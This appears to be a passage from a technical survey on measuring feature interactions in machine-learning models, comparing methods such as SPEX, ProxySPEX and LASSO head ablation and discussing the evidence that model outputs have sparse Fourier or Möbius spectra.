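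Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none receives another's output. Interactions between them must arise either when later parts of the network combine their outputs or from how the experiment measures interactions. Two choices in the experiment could create such interactions.

One possible explanation is the rescaling. If a layer keeps 16 of its 32 heads, the factor is 2. Removing one more head raises it to 32/15, or about 2.13, which strengthens the other 15 heads by about 7%. Removing a head therefore directly changes the contributions of the other heads in its layer, but not those of heads in other layers. The rescaling is the same at every depth, so it doesn't explain the rise by itself, but its effect on the answer could well vary with depth.

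The other problem is the use of accuracy as the value function. Suppose the right answer leads by 1.5 and two heads each contribute 1 to that lead. Removing either head leaves a lead of 0.5, and removing both makes the answer wrong. Accuracy falls only when both heads are missing, which looks like redundancy even though their contributions add up. Using the size of the lead as the value function would avoid this.

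The shares also don't measure how much accuracy varied. If removing late heads hardly affects the answers, 39% of the energy could be a very small amount of variation in accuracy. Butler and colleagues report no R² for these surrogates.

The pruning results also depend on extrapolation. Hardly any of the 5,000 masks would keep more than 65 of the 96 heads, but the surrogate is used to choose which 80 to keep. The study covers only one model and one school subject, and it doesn't check the interactions against a circuit that is already understood.

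### Treating interactions as noise

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, search the whole model at once. They set random groups of heads to zero, measure accuracy on a small set of questions, and fit a LASSO with one effect per head, treating any interaction as noise.

Among the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, 100 evaluations were enough to find five that matter for mathematics. Removing them lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by about 41 percentage points on average, but lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by only 1 point. Two of the five heads account for 35 of the 41 points. An earlier study of arithmetic in the same model had found that one of these two attends to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. This agreement supports the result, and the US history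 study has no similar check.

Bair and colleagues also ran ProxySPEX on the maths task. Removing the top five heads from each method gave these results.

| Method | Heads searched | Evaluations | Change on GSM8K (points) | Change on arithmetic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 96 (layers 14–16) | 500 | −41.9 | −61.2 |
| Bair and colleagues | 1,024 | 300 | −41.1 | −61.2 |
| Bair and colleagues | 1,024 | 100 | −34.1 | −46.1 |

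They conclude that modelling interactions is unnecessary for their purpose, which is reasonable when a few heads have strong effects of their own. But they don't test whether interactions improve predictions, and they give ProxySPEX only a tenth of the evaluations that Butler and colleagues used, though they also make its search easier by restricting it to the layers that contain both of the main heads.

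Their results suggest that interactions are not negligible. They compared a greedy search, which removes the most important head, measures all the others again, and repeats, with a single pass that measures each head once and takes the top five. If the heads' effects added up, both searches would choose the same heads. But removing the heads chosen by the greedy search lowered rhyming accuracy by 59.3 points, compared with 43.4 for those chosen by the single pass. For swearing, the drops were 87.5 and 59.9 points. The greedy search took 5,120 evaluations, five times as many as the single pass.

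*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) selects heads by setting each candidate to zero on its own and comparing the damage to the target task with the damage to other tasks. This selection could miss a head that matters only in combination with others. For each selected group of five heads, the study measures all 31 nonempty subsets with the rest of the network intact, which gives the interactions among the five directly. As a further diagnostic, it sets 32 heads at a time to zero in 256 random masks and fits the outputs with orthogonal matching pursuit, which builds a formula one term at a time. A follow-up uses 1,024 masks of only eight heads to limit the side effects of removing many at once.

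### Training images

When the features are training examples, every query requires training a new model. Butler and colleagues avoided this by reusing 300,000 image classifiers that Ilyas and colleagues had trained for an earlier study. Each was trained on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The value function for a test image is the classifier's logit for the correct class minus its highest logit for any other class, so the same 300,000 classifiers can be used for every test image.

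Butler and colleagues analysed 60 test images, six from each class. Their budget was about 0.38·n·log2(n), less than a fifth of their smallest budget for text. There are about 1.25 billion pairs of training images.

They converted each surrogate to Möbius coefficients and looked for two kinds of interaction.

- **Synergistic:** the images help the classifier more together than their separate effects would suggest. Among images of the test image's own class, this means a large positive coefficient.
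- **Redundant:** the images contain similar information, so having both adds less than the sum of their effects. Among images of the same class, this means a large negative coefficient.

The signs are reversed for sets that include an image from another class, because such images tend to lower the correct class's score. For each test image, Butler and colleagues took the strongest interaction of each kind.

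The redundant pairs look similar to the test image, which is decent evidence for the method because the selection rule doesn't use appearance. The synergistic pairs are harder to judge. Butler and colleagues suggest that their images contribute complementary features, but a reader can find a plausible explanation for almost any two photographs. The rule also picks the strongest candidate for every test image, even when that candidate is weak.

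The paper acknowledges that the definition is a heuristic. For one test image of a frog, the top synergistic pair is two bird photographs that are in fact redundant, which the paper attributes to strong higher-order interactions among the birds. The Möbius basis makes such mistakes more likely, because a pair's coefficient describes a classifier trained on only those two images, while the actual classifiers were each trained on 25,000. The Banzhaf interaction would be a more natural score because it averages over random training sets of about that size.

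The direct test of an interaction between two training images would be to retrain the classifier without each image separately and then without both. Butler and colleagues do not report this test or an R² for these surrogates. The poster describes ProxySPEX as the first method efficient enough to learn interactions between training examples, but 300,000 training runs are feasible only for small models.

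### What single-component measurements miss

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, studies when an analysis of a network's internal parts needs interactions at all. The starting point is the equation

y = A·x + w.

Each row of A specifies which components one intervention changes and by how much. The vector x lists the unknown effects, y lists the measured changes in output divided by the size ε of the intervention, and w is the part of y that the linear formula does not capture.

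Suppose that changing component i or component j alone has no effect, but changing both does. For small changes u_i and u_j, the output changes by H·u_i·u_j, where H is the strength of the interaction. The gradient is zero for both components, and Erramilli proves that gradients and single-component measurements cannot identify such an interaction, however many of them a researcher collects. Changing both components by ε shifts the output by ε²·H, which is ε·H after division by ε.

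This result is less of a problem for random masks, which change many components at once. An additive fit over random masks still finds features 2 and 3 of the made-up function, although it assigns them separate effects. It misses a pure parity entirely.

The remedy is to add a column to A for every pair of components, containing the product of their two entries in each row. With 64 components, A then has 64 + 2,016 = 2,080 columns. Erramilli proves that sparse recovery has the usual error guarantee if this larger table is well conditioned, which roughly means that no small group of its columns nearly duplicates another. A design that works for single components may not meet this condition.

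For example, with three components, one intervention could change all three together and three others could change one each. These four interventions separate the individual effects. But the products for the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} all equal 1 in the joint intervention and 0 in the others, so the data cannot show which pair is responsible for an unexpected result. If the entries are instead random signs, +1 or −1, the products are parities and do not overlap on average. The condition is then much easier to satisfy, for the same reason that random masks suit the Fourier basis.

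### A planted test and a known circuit

Erramilli first tested the method on an artificial function of 64 components. Only two single effects and two pairs were nonzero, out of 2,080 possible terms. With 256 measurements, every method without pair terms had an R² below 0.5 on new interventions. When pair terms were included, orthogonal matching pursuit needed only 64 to 72 measurements to reach an R² of 0.95 and find nearly all the planted pairs, whereas measuring each pair separately would take 2,016.

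In a test with 96 noisy measurements, the method still found the pairs at noise levels that made its predictions inaccurate. Finding an interaction is therefore easier than measuring its size. The artificial function contained exactly the kind of terms that the method fits, so these results show how well the method works under ideal conditions.

A more realistic test used GPT-2 small and a well-studied circuit for sentences such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", where the right next word is "Bob". Earlier researchers had identified three primary heads that promote "Bob", eight backup heads that matter more when the primary ones fail, and two negative heads that suppress names already being copied.

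On one sentence template, removing the primary heads lowered Bob's lead over Alice by 0.463 logits, and removing the backup heads lowered it by 0.350. Removing both lowered it by 1.869, more than twice the sum. The negative heads interact with the primary heads even more strongly. Averaged over eight kinds of sentence, removing the negative heads raised Bob's lead by 2.270, and removing the primary heads lowered it by 0.304. If these effects added, removing both would raise the lead by 1.966, but it rose by only 0.136, because without the primary heads there is little evidence for "Bob" left for the negative heads to suppress.

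The table shows the size of each interaction and how well a formula that included it predicted the results of removing new combinations of heads. A formula without interactions had an R² of 0.752.

| Groups of heads | Interaction, replacing outputs with averages | Interaction, replacing outputs with zeros | R² with this interaction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary and backup | 1.08 | 1.27 | 0.774 |
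| Primary and negative | 1.83 | 1.68 | 0.887 |
| Backup and negative | about 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.754 |

The ranking is the same under both kinds of ablation, so it probably doesn't depend on how harsh zero ablation is. The R² values come from 240 masks on a single sentence template. R² reached 0.907 with all three interactions included, and the direct measurements also showed a remaining three-way interaction.

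This experiment shows that interactions between heads can be large and can match a known mechanism. It doesn't test whether a method can find these interactions without being given the groups, because Erramilli took the groups from earlier work and fitted only the interactions between them. Running SPEX or ProxySPEX on the same 13 heads without the group labels, or on all 144 heads of the model, would test that.

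### Interactions depend on the choice of components

Whether an interaction appears also depends on how the researcher divides up the network. Erramilli showed this with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers whose internal variables are known. Two of the programs detected an "A" followed by a "B". When the features included the detector's output, a formula with only single-feature effects predicted the result perfectly. When the features were just the current and previous letters, the same kind of formula explained about half of the variance, and adding pairwise effects made the fit perfect again.

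Sparse autoencoders raise the same issue, since a learned direction may already combine simpler ones. That could be one reason Ma and colleagues often found single-feature effects nearly sufficient.

Erramilli's last experiment steered Qwen-2.5-7B along eight directions, one in each of eight layers, and measured how strongly the model favoured refusing a request. A formula with single effects and corrections for scale reached an R² of 0.9829 on new interventions. Adding terms for all 28 pairs raised R² to 0.9835 but did not detectably reduce the average absolute error. The 95% interval for the relative improvement in that error ran from −3.6% to 5.7%, so a small benefit remains possible.

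## How good is the evidence that model outputs are sparse?

Every recovery method described so far relies on sparsity, which can refer to three different claims. The weakest is that a short surrogate predicts a model's masked outputs well. A stronger claim is that the model's full spectrum has only a few non-negligible coefficients. The strongest, which an explanation requires, is that the terms in the surrogate are also the model's own largest terms. Published tests mostly measure prediction, using R², so their support for the other two claims depends on what a high R² implies.

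### From R² to coefficients

Parity patterns are orthogonal, so the surrogate's prediction error over all masks equals the error in its coefficients. This is Parseval's identity. If F̂(T) is the surrogate's coefficient for the set T, then

1 − R² = Σ (F(T) − F̂(T))² / Σ F(T)²,

where the upper sum runs over all sets and the lower one over the nonempty sets.

A good R² from a surrogate with few terms is therefore sound evidence that the spectrum is approximately sparse. On film reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, the surrogates in *SPEX* have about 82 terms and an average R² of 0.71. The best 82 terms would do at least as well, so roughly 82 coefficients account for at least 71% of the variance on average. Linear methods, which score each of more than a thousand words, reach only 0.59.

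R² is weaker evidence about individual terms. Butler and colleagues write that high faithfulness implies accurate coefficients, which is true of the coefficients taken together. At an R² of 0.97, the surrogate can't have missed any coefficient that explains more than 3% of the variance, but at 0.71 the limit is 29%. A single coefficient could then be wrong by up to 0.54 standard deviations of the output, whereas 82 equal terms sharing 71% of the variance would each be only 0.09 standard deviations.

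R² also doesn't show how many terms make up the unexplained part. The additive surrogate for the made-up function f = 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3 leaves out one coefficient, 0.75 on {2,3}, and has an R² of 0.79. If that term were replaced in the function by 5,625 three-way parities among 40 features, each with a coefficient of 0.01, the squares of the omitted coefficients would still sum to 0.5625 and R² would still be 0.79. The surrogate would then need 5,625 more terms to be exact, instead of one.

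### Why do the counts fall as texts get longer?

The table shows the average number of coefficients that Kang and colleagues recovered with SPEX, using 256 bins per hash.

| Features | Film reviews (words) | DROP (words) | HotpotQA (sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 370 | – | 108 |
| 16–31 | 209 | – | 96 |
| 32–63 | 150 | 77 | 79 |
| 64–127 | 118 | 56 | 73 |
| 128–255 | 114 | 59 | – |
| 256–511 | 100 | 57 | – |
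| 512–1,023 | 86 | 36 | – |
| 1,024–2,047 | 82 | – | – |

Kang and colleagues also divide these counts by the number of possible interactions, 2^n. The resulting share falls from 37% for the shortest reviews to about 10^−302 for the longest. The share for the longest reviews is tiny because 2^n is huge, and any method that returns a hundred terms would give a similarly tiny share, whatever the model does. A share of 37% is not sparse. For most of these short reviews, SPEX makes at least as many queries as there are masks, so its R² of 1.00 there shows only that it can reproduce a small function.

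As the reviews get longer, R² falls from 1.00 to 0.71 along with the number of terms. If the spectrum were simply getting sparser, SPEX should recover it more easily and R² should stay high. Longer reviews may still depend on fewer terms, partly because of DistilBERT's 512-token limit.

Limited detection explains both declines. A 1,500-word review gets no more bins than a 20-word review. As more words contribute small effects, the noise in each bin rises and the weaker coefficients become undetectable.

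Under ideal conditions, peeling with 256 bins per hash can recover about 600 coefficients, so SPEX should reach an R² close to 1 on a review whose spectrum has only 200 nonzero coefficients, all of order five or less. Apart from estimation errors and unlucky collisions, the missing 29% must therefore consist either of more terms than SPEX can separate or of terms above order five.

The hierarchy measurements by Butler and colleagues also suggest that detection was limited. In their measurements, SPEX reached an R² above 0.9 on reviews of 256 to 512 words, presumably with more masks. With 256 bins, it had recovered only 100 terms and reached an R² of only 0.76 at about this length. Their R² also rose steadily as they kept more of the recovered coefficients. The counts in the table are therefore better read as what SPEX could detect with a fixed number of bins than as the number of interactions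 in the model.

### Spectra computed in full

With ten features there are only 1,024 masks, so researchers can compute every coefficient without a recovery algorithm. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, computed all the Möbius coefficients for three language models on 1,000 sentences from the SQuAD question-answering dataset, using ten words from each sentence as features. They counted an interaction as salient if it exceeded 5% of the largest one.

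| Model | Salient interactions, out of 1,024 | Upper bound from their theorem | Sentences where the average output rises with the number of words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 29 | 198 | 89.9% |
| LLaMA-7B | 51 | 293 | 84.5% |
| Aquila-7B | 30 | 184 | 87.5% |

This is the most direct evidence for sparsity in language models. It is stronger because it uses the Möbius basis, which magnifies noise and so tends to make a spectrum look denser. But the number of salient interactions varied widely between sentences for OPT-1.3B, with a standard deviation of 52, nearly twice the mean. Almost a thousand smaller interactions per sentence also fall below the threshold, and the count doesn't show how much they add up to. Ren and colleagues report that the strength of these interactions falls off roughly exponentially.

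Ten words are also very few. Salient interactions made up 3% to 5% of the possible ones, but 3% of the triples in a 1,000-word prompt would be about five million. A small experiment can't show whether the number of interactions grows that fast.

*Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* reports about 22 salient interactions per image for a small network that reads handwritten digits, with AND and OR terms combined. It also notes that nobody has proved that such mixed descriptions are sparse.

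The evidence is less clear for protein language models. In *On Recovering Higher-order Interactions from Protein Language Models*, Tsui and Aghazadeh (2024) studied ESM2, a model trained on protein sequences. They chose ten positions in a protein (13 in one case), allowed each to switch to one randomly chosen amino acid, and ran the model on every combination, keeping the rest of the protein unchanged. They did this for 228 sets of mutations in three proteins and computed the full Fourier spectrum each time.

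For the tumour protein P53, about 10% of the coefficients up to order five exceeded the study's threshold. For green fluorescent protein and a protein domain called GB1, about half did, or about 320 of the 638 possible coefficients for ten positions. The figure varied between 20% and 80% even within one protein. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary because it compares the size of a coefficient with a variance, so multiplying all outputs by ten would change the count. Kang and colleagues cite this study for the observation that a few interactions often drive language-model outputs, but its results for two of the three proteins were closer to the opposite.

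Tsui and Aghazadeh also tested a sparse algorithm on GB1, this time allowing all 20 amino acids at each position. It ran the model on about seven million of the 20^10 possible sequences and reached an R² of 0.72 at one group of sites and 0.66 at another. It found no interaction above order two, but the full transforms put 3% and 10% of the variance at order three or higher. The two analyses cover different sets of mutations, so the comparison is not exact, but it shows how a reasonably accurate surrogate can miss all interactions above order two. *ORBIT-FMIB* (2026) credits the study with recovering higher-order interactions, but Tsui and Aghazadeh use that term for pairs too.

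Laboratory data on proteins can't settle whether the outputs of language models are sparse, because a model can be more complicated than the protein landscape it represents. Tsui and Aghazadeh note that some studies of real proteins consider only single effects and pairwise interactions physically meaningful, whereas ESM2 also relies on three-way interactions.

### What the theory covers

Ren and colleagues also prove that interactions are sparse under three conditions.

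1. No interaction exceeds some order M.
2. The average output rises, or at least never falls, as more features are kept.
3. The average output doesn't drop too fast as features are masked. With m′ of m features left, it must be at least (m′/m)^p times its value at m, for some constant p.

The first condition assumes low order, so the proof derives one of the two usual assumptions, sparsity, from the other. The bound on the number of salient interactions of each order grows roughly like n^p, and p was between about 0.9 and 1.5 in the tests on language models. For n = 1,000 words and p = 1.5, this is about 32,000 per order before other factors. That is far fewer than the 166 million possible triples but far more than the 82 terms of a SPEX surrogate. The bound also becomes weak when positive and negative interactions of the same order nearly cancel.

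"Her acting never fails to impress" seems to violate the second condition, that the average score rises steadily as more words are kept. In its seven-term surrogate, the average score relative to the fully masked sentence is 0.62 with one word kept, −0.34 with four and 0.54 with the whole sentence. The surrogate is still sparse, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Ren and colleagues also found that sentences without a steadily rising average had more salient interactions, but still only 43 to 80.

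Other theoretical work concerns which functions transformers learn easily. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use average sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped, averaged over inputs. For outputs of ±1, it equals Σ |T|·F(T)², the average order of the Fourier coefficients weighted by their squares. They prove that if a transformer's average sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, tiny changes to its weights substantially alter its outputs on long inputs. Training is therefore unlikely to find such functions.

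Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on random ten-bit functions, using only some of the 1,024 possible inputs. Across all the inputs, the learned functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals, replicating a finding of *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022). According to Hahn and Rofin, Abbe and colleagues proved a bias towards low-degree functions only for simpler models and had only three example functions as evidence for transformers.

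Hahn and Rofin's theorem concerns infinitely long inputs and transformer encoders, whereas most language models are decoders. It describes the functions a network computes across all inputs, which is not quite the same as one trained model's response to masking a single prompt. It is also not evidence against interactions of order five or even 20, because it applies only to orders that grow with the length of the input.

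Low order does not imply sparsity. Transformers learn a majority vote well, and a majority vote over 1,001 features has a nonzero coefficient on every odd-sized set. The 1,001 single-feature coefficients together carry about 64% of the variance, but they are all equal, so the best surrogate with 100 terms has an R² of about 0.06.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove a result that seems to point away from sparsity in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. For long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely has some inputs on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Functions without such inputs are unlearnable in their framework. These include the parity of a few bits and the function that returns the first bit, which are among the sparsest functions in the Fourier basis. Transformers learn these functions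 well in experiments, as Hahn and Rofin point out, so the theorem has little bearing on inputs of ordinary length. But it is a reason not to cite this line of theory as evidence for sparse spectra, as opposed to low-order ones.

### Half of the words are missing

*SPEX* and *ProxySPEX* compute every R² on uniform random masks, which hide about half of the features. For a 1,000-word text, nearly every such mask keeps between 440 and 560 scattered words, and one mask in 32 keeps all of a given five-word phrase. A claim about the full text is therefore an extrapolation from these masked versions.

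The extrapolation can fail badly. Suppose the coefficients of the 5,625 three-way parities in the earlier example all have the same sign. The parities' combined contribution is typically 0.75 in size on random masks. On the intact input every three-way parity equals −1, so their combined contribution is 56.25 in size. This is an extreme case, but R² over random masks would not rule it out.

The choice of masks also affects how large interactions appear to be. If masks keep each feature independently with probability p, products of the terms (x − p)/√(p(1−p)) for different features are orthogonal on those masks, and Parseval's identity still holds. At p = 1/2 these products are the ordinary parities, apart from signs. For three simple functions, the table gives the share of the output's variance that comes from the interaction between two features.

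| Function of two features | 10% kept | 50% kept | 90% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 82% | 33% | 5% |
| OR | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| Parity | 22% | 100% | 22% |

When only a tenth of the features are missing, an AND behaves almost additively, while an OR is dominated by redundancy. Uniform masking weights AND and OR interactions equally, so a surrogate fitted to uniform masks may overweight synergy and underweight redundancy when the goal is to predict the effect of deleting a few words.

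Some older methods use other weightings. LIME gives more weight to lightly masked inputs, but this made little difference in the tests by Kang and colleagues, where its R² was within 0.02 of that of Banzhaf values on reviews and DROP. If LIME reweighted uniform masks, this is unsurprising for long texts, because all such masks are about equally far from the original. Shapley weighting made more difference on DROP passages of 32 to 63 words, where second-order Faith-Shapley had an R² of 0.17, compared with 0.53 for second-order Faith-Banzhaf. Part of this gap may be estimation error, but the test also used uniform masks, for which Faith-Banzhaf is optimal. Kang and colleagues did not report R² on lightly masked inputs, where the ranking might differ.

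SPEX can't easily switch to lighter masks, because its aliasing identity needs masks that combine by XOR, and combinations of its random rows keep about half of the features. ProxySPEX can, because it can fit its trees to any set of masks. Lighter masking would require more queries to find redundancy. If masks kept 90% of the features, about 50 of 5,000 would hide a given pair of features and about five would hide a given triple.

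## What happens when the spectrum is dense or of high order?

On the longest film reviews, SPEX left 29% of the variance unexplained. How serious this is depends on the cause, which could be thousands of tiny effects, a few interactions too large for the decoder, or an artefact of how the output is measured. Some of these causes lower R², which makes them easy to notice, but others leave R² high even though the explanation is wrong.

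### Too many coefficients for the bins

With three hashes of 256 bins, SPEX has 768 bins, and peeling can recover at most about 628 coefficients of similar size. Functions that are simple to describe can exceed this limit. Suppose the output is a sum of five-way ANDs on separate features. Each AND adds 31 Fourier coefficients to the shared constant, so twenty ANDs have 621, which is already close to the limit. Recovery drops sharply beyond it, and with 768 coefficients, peeling leaves 78% of them unrecovered.

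Ten ten-way ANDs on separate features have 10,231 coefficients, about 40 per bin. SPEX cannot recover even one such AND at this setting. A hash with eight rows maps the 1,024 subsets of ten features to at most 256 bins, with the same number of subsets in each occupied bin. Whichever random matrix SPEX draws, every coefficient of the AND shares its bin with at least three others of the same magnitude, so there are no singleton bins and peeling cannot start.

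For all ten ANDs, ideal peeling would need 8,192 bins per hash, because 4,096 are slightly too few. Identifying sets of ten features also requires a code that corrects ten errors, which takes 76 shifts for 100 features. The total is 3 × 8,192 × 77, or about 1.9 million queries. The adaptive algorithm FASMT, which works in the AND basis, would need at most 601 queries for the same function, but it requires that outputs be exact and that no group of coefficients sum to zero.

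### A dense tail

In practice, coefficients differ in size, and the largest may stand out even in a crowded bin, where the small ones act as noise. One can estimate a single coefficient by multiplying the outputs on m random masks by that coefficient's parity pattern and averaging the results. Every other coefficient contributes an error of random sign, and the variance of the estimate is about V/m, where V is the variance of the output.

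Suppose 10,000 terms share V equally. Each has size 0.01·√V, which equals the standard error at m = 10,000 masks, so no term stands out. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, and the largest chance fluctuation among that many estimates is about five standard errors. A real pair needs about 250,000 masks to exceed it. A regression that fits all the terms together can work with fewer masks, but it needs at least 10,000 because it has 10,000 values to determine.

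The tail also limits which terms SPEX accepts. Kang and colleagues treat the other coefficients in a bin as noise. Each bin value averages 256 outputs, so the noise variance is 1/256 of the tail's energy. To pass the 0.9 correlation test, a coefficient's square must be at least 4.3 times the noise variance, or about 1/60 of the tail's energy. If the tail carries half of the output's variance, every accepted term must carry at least 0.8% of the variance, and at most 60 terms can make up the other half.

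For the longest film reviews, where R² is 0.71, the same calculation allows at most about 150 terms, and SPEX found 82 on average. A short list from SPEX is therefore partly due to the tail, since a denser tail raises the threshold that every other term must meet.

### Interactions of high order

A ten-way AND is active in one random mask out of 1,024. Suppose it adds 5 to an output whose standard deviation is otherwise 1. It increases the variance by 25/1,024, or 0.024, so a surrogate that misses it can still have an R² of 0.976. On the unmasked prompt, however, the surrogate is wrong by five standard deviations. Among 5,000 random masks, about five would activate the AND, and a regression would probably treat their outputs as outliers. For a 20-way AND, even 43,008 masks would have a 4% chance of including one that activates it.

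A high-order parity, by contrast, affects every mask, so it can carry a large share of the variance. SPEX sets t = 5, so even without noise it isn't guaranteed to recover a parity of six features. The decoder normally finds no valid codeword. It could return a wrong set only if a smaller set had nearly the same check bits and were in the same bin, which is very unlikely.

If the whole output is such a parity, SPEX returns an empty surrogate with an R² of 0. One bin in each hash still keeps the same absolute value under every shift, as a singleton does, although the decoder cannot recover its set of features. A code that corrects ten errors would recover the set, but for 93 to 179 features it would need 59,136 queries instead of 31,488.

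ProxySPEX has more trouble with pure parities, as the test with five-way parities showed, because its trees need lower-order effects to follow.

Some researchers argue that trained networks rarely contain interactions of this kind. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) calls extremely high-order interactions overfitted patterns that a well-trained network is unlikely to learn. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) says that the third condition in Ren and colleagues' theorem rules out outputs dominated by dense, extremely high-order interactions. That condition requires the average output to fall no faster than the share of features kept, raised to a power p.

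The condition excludes a model that consists of a ten-way AND. With 100 features, keeping half lowers the AND's average output to 0.06% of its full value, which corresponds to a p of nearly 11. Ren and colleagues measured values of p between about 0.9 and 1.5. But the condition concerns the average output, which would hardly change if a ten-way AND were added to a large additive effect. That AND could still decide the answer to the full prompt.

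### The output scale

A spectrum can also be dense only because of the scale on which the output is measured. Let

f(x) = exp(Σ a_i·x_i).

The logarithm of f is a sum with one term per feature. The function f itself is a product of factors 1 + (e^(a_i) − 1)·x_i, and multiplying it out gives a nonzero Möbius coefficient for each of the 2^n sets of features. If every a_i is 0.5, the coefficient of a set of k features is about 0.65^k.

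With ten features, f equals 148 on the full input, but the constant, single features and pairs together contribute only 26. Ren and colleagues count an interaction as salient if it exceeds 5% of the largest. By that standard, f has 967 salient interactions out of 1,023, and its logarithm has ten.

In the Fourier basis, low-order terms explain less of the variance of f as the number of features grows. With ten features, single-feature terms explain 76% of it. With 100 features they explain less than 2%, and all 79 million terms up to order five together reach an R² of 0.50. On the logarithmic scale, however, a formula with 100 single-feature effects would be exact.

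Language models involve such a transformation whenever a researcher uses a probability as the value function, because the model computes the probability from logits. Suppose two sentences each add 4 to the logit of the correct answer, and together add 8.

| Logit with both masked | Probability: neither kept | One kept | Both kept | Interaction on the probability scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.119 | 0.881 | +0.645 |
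| −2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.998 | −0.645 |

The sentences look synergistic in one case and redundant in the other only because the starting points differ. Kang and colleagues avoid this by using logits and log-probabilities. But neither scale is neutral. If the probability were 0.1 plus 0.4 for each sentence, taking the logarithm would create an interaction of −1.02.

### Learning the scale from the data

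Jialai She (2025), in *Beyond Additivity*, proposes estimating the right scale together with the scores. The method, Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression, looks for an increasing function T such that

T(f(S)) ≈ Σ T(β_i), summed over the features i in S,

where f has been shifted so that its value on the empty input is zero, and only a fixed number of the scores β_i may be nonzero. With T(v) = log(1 + v), for example, the model covers the exponential function above. If T rises very steeply, it comes close to a rule where only the strongest feature counts.

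The algorithm alternates between two steps. With the scores fixed, it finds the increasing curve that best fits the sums. With the curve fixed, it updates the scores, keeps the largest ones and rescales them. The user chooses how many scores to keep but doesn't have to specify a formula for the curve.

In simulations with ten features, the method closely recovered six curves. In another simulation, three features mattered and the number of irrelevant ones varied. The method found all three at noise levels up to 0.05, even with 25 features in total. With 25 features and a noise level of 0.2, it found 62% of the relevant features on average.

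Its tests on real data show how much the scale can affect ordinary Shapley values. For a model of Boston house prices, the paper measured each subset of features by its mean squared error and then by an exponential function of that error. Under the exponential measure, the distance to employment centres went from a minor factor to a leading one, and several other features received negative values. The method's scores hardly changed. In a credit-risk model, changing the scale made a spurious negative Shapley value for length of residence nearly four times as large, while the method's value for that feature stayed near zero.

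These experiments explain a model's overall performance on tabular data, not its output on one prompt, and the largest has 25 features. Most use every subset of the features, but the one on the 20-feature credit model uses a sample of 1,000 subsets. The paper gives no evidence of how the method would work with hundreds of words.

She argues that much apparent interaction is a distortion of the value function, and the exponential example supports this, but a learned scale can also hide real interactions. If two features each raise the output, and together raise it further than either does alone, some increasing curve makes their effects additive, whatever the model computes. This is harder with many features, because one curve has to fit every subset.

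Some interactions remain under every increasing rescaling of the output. In the made-up function f = 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3, features 2 and 3 have no effect by themselves but together raise the output to 3. An additive model of the rescaled output would have to give each of them a score of zero, so it could not reproduce their joint effect. An interaction also remains whenever a feature's effect changes sign between contexts, as when a negating word raises the score in one and lowers it in another.

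### Which failures are visible?

R² on random masks detects most of these problems, provided that the masks were not used to select or fit the interactions. Suppose a function of 512 features has no detectable pairs, and a method picks the 200 pairs with the strongest correlations in 9,216 masks. By chance alone, these pairs appear to explain about 26% of the variance in those masks. On new masks, their R² is about −0.26.

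| Cause | Sign during recovery | R² on new random masks | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many similar coefficients | few bins decode | low | decode again with fewer bins and compare |
| Dense tail | nearly all bins have similar energy | low | decode again with fewer bins and compare |
| Parity of order six or more | a few bins keep one size but do not decode | low if the parity is large | a code that corrects more errors |
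| AND of many features | none | high | query the full prompt |
| Unsuitable output scale | many terms at every order | low or moderate | refit to the logits or logarithms |
| Cancelling coefficients in an adaptive AND search | none | low or negative | query random masks |
| Random variation in the outputs | resembles a dense tail | low | query the same masks twice |

Decoding with fewer bins needs no new queries, because the masks for 16 or 64 bins are a subset of those for 256. If the number of recovered terms still rises steeply from 64 to 256 bins, the list is probably incomplete.

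When several documents contain the answer, cancellation causes FASMT to drop all but one of them, yet the result is consistent with all of the algorithm's own queries. With three such documents, the formula it returns has an R² of −2.4 on random masks, so a test on random masks is advisable whenever redundancy is likely.

A missed high-order AND is harder to find, because R² stays high and repeated runs agree even though the explanation is wrong. One query on the full prompt reveals a large error there, and removing one feature at a time, which takes n queries, shows which features are involved. These checks only cover inputs close to the full prompt. They would miss an AND of 20 features that the full prompt does not activate, but that AND would be irrelevant to explaining the prompt.

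Querying pairs of masks can also measure a function's order without finding any of its terms. The first mask in each pair is random, and the second is a copy with each feature toggled with probability 5%. For a parity of k features, the product of its values on the two masks averages 0.9^k. The correlation between the function's outputs on the two masks is therefore an average of 0.9^k, weighted by the energy at each order k.

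The correlation is 0.90 for an additive function, 0.59 for a function whose energy is all at order five, and 0.35 for one whose energy is all at order ten. For the exponential function with 100 features, it is 0.57 before taking logarithms and 0.90 afterwards. If the outputs are roughly normally distributed, 1,000 pairs of masks, or 2,000 queries, estimate the correlation with a standard error of about 0.006 at 0.90, 0.02 at 0.59 and 0.03 at 0.35, which is enough to tell these three values apart. The correlation does not depend on the number of terms. A sum of 1,000 equal single-word effects also has a correlation of 0.90, although 200 of its terms explain only 20% of its variance.

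### Published tests and criticism

Kang and colleagues do not test how dense a spectrum has to be before SPEX fails. The clearest published stress test is Butler and colleagues' use of five-way parities, which target boosted trees. Jia and colleagues used synthetic functions that were sparse by construction, and they did not test SPEX on them.

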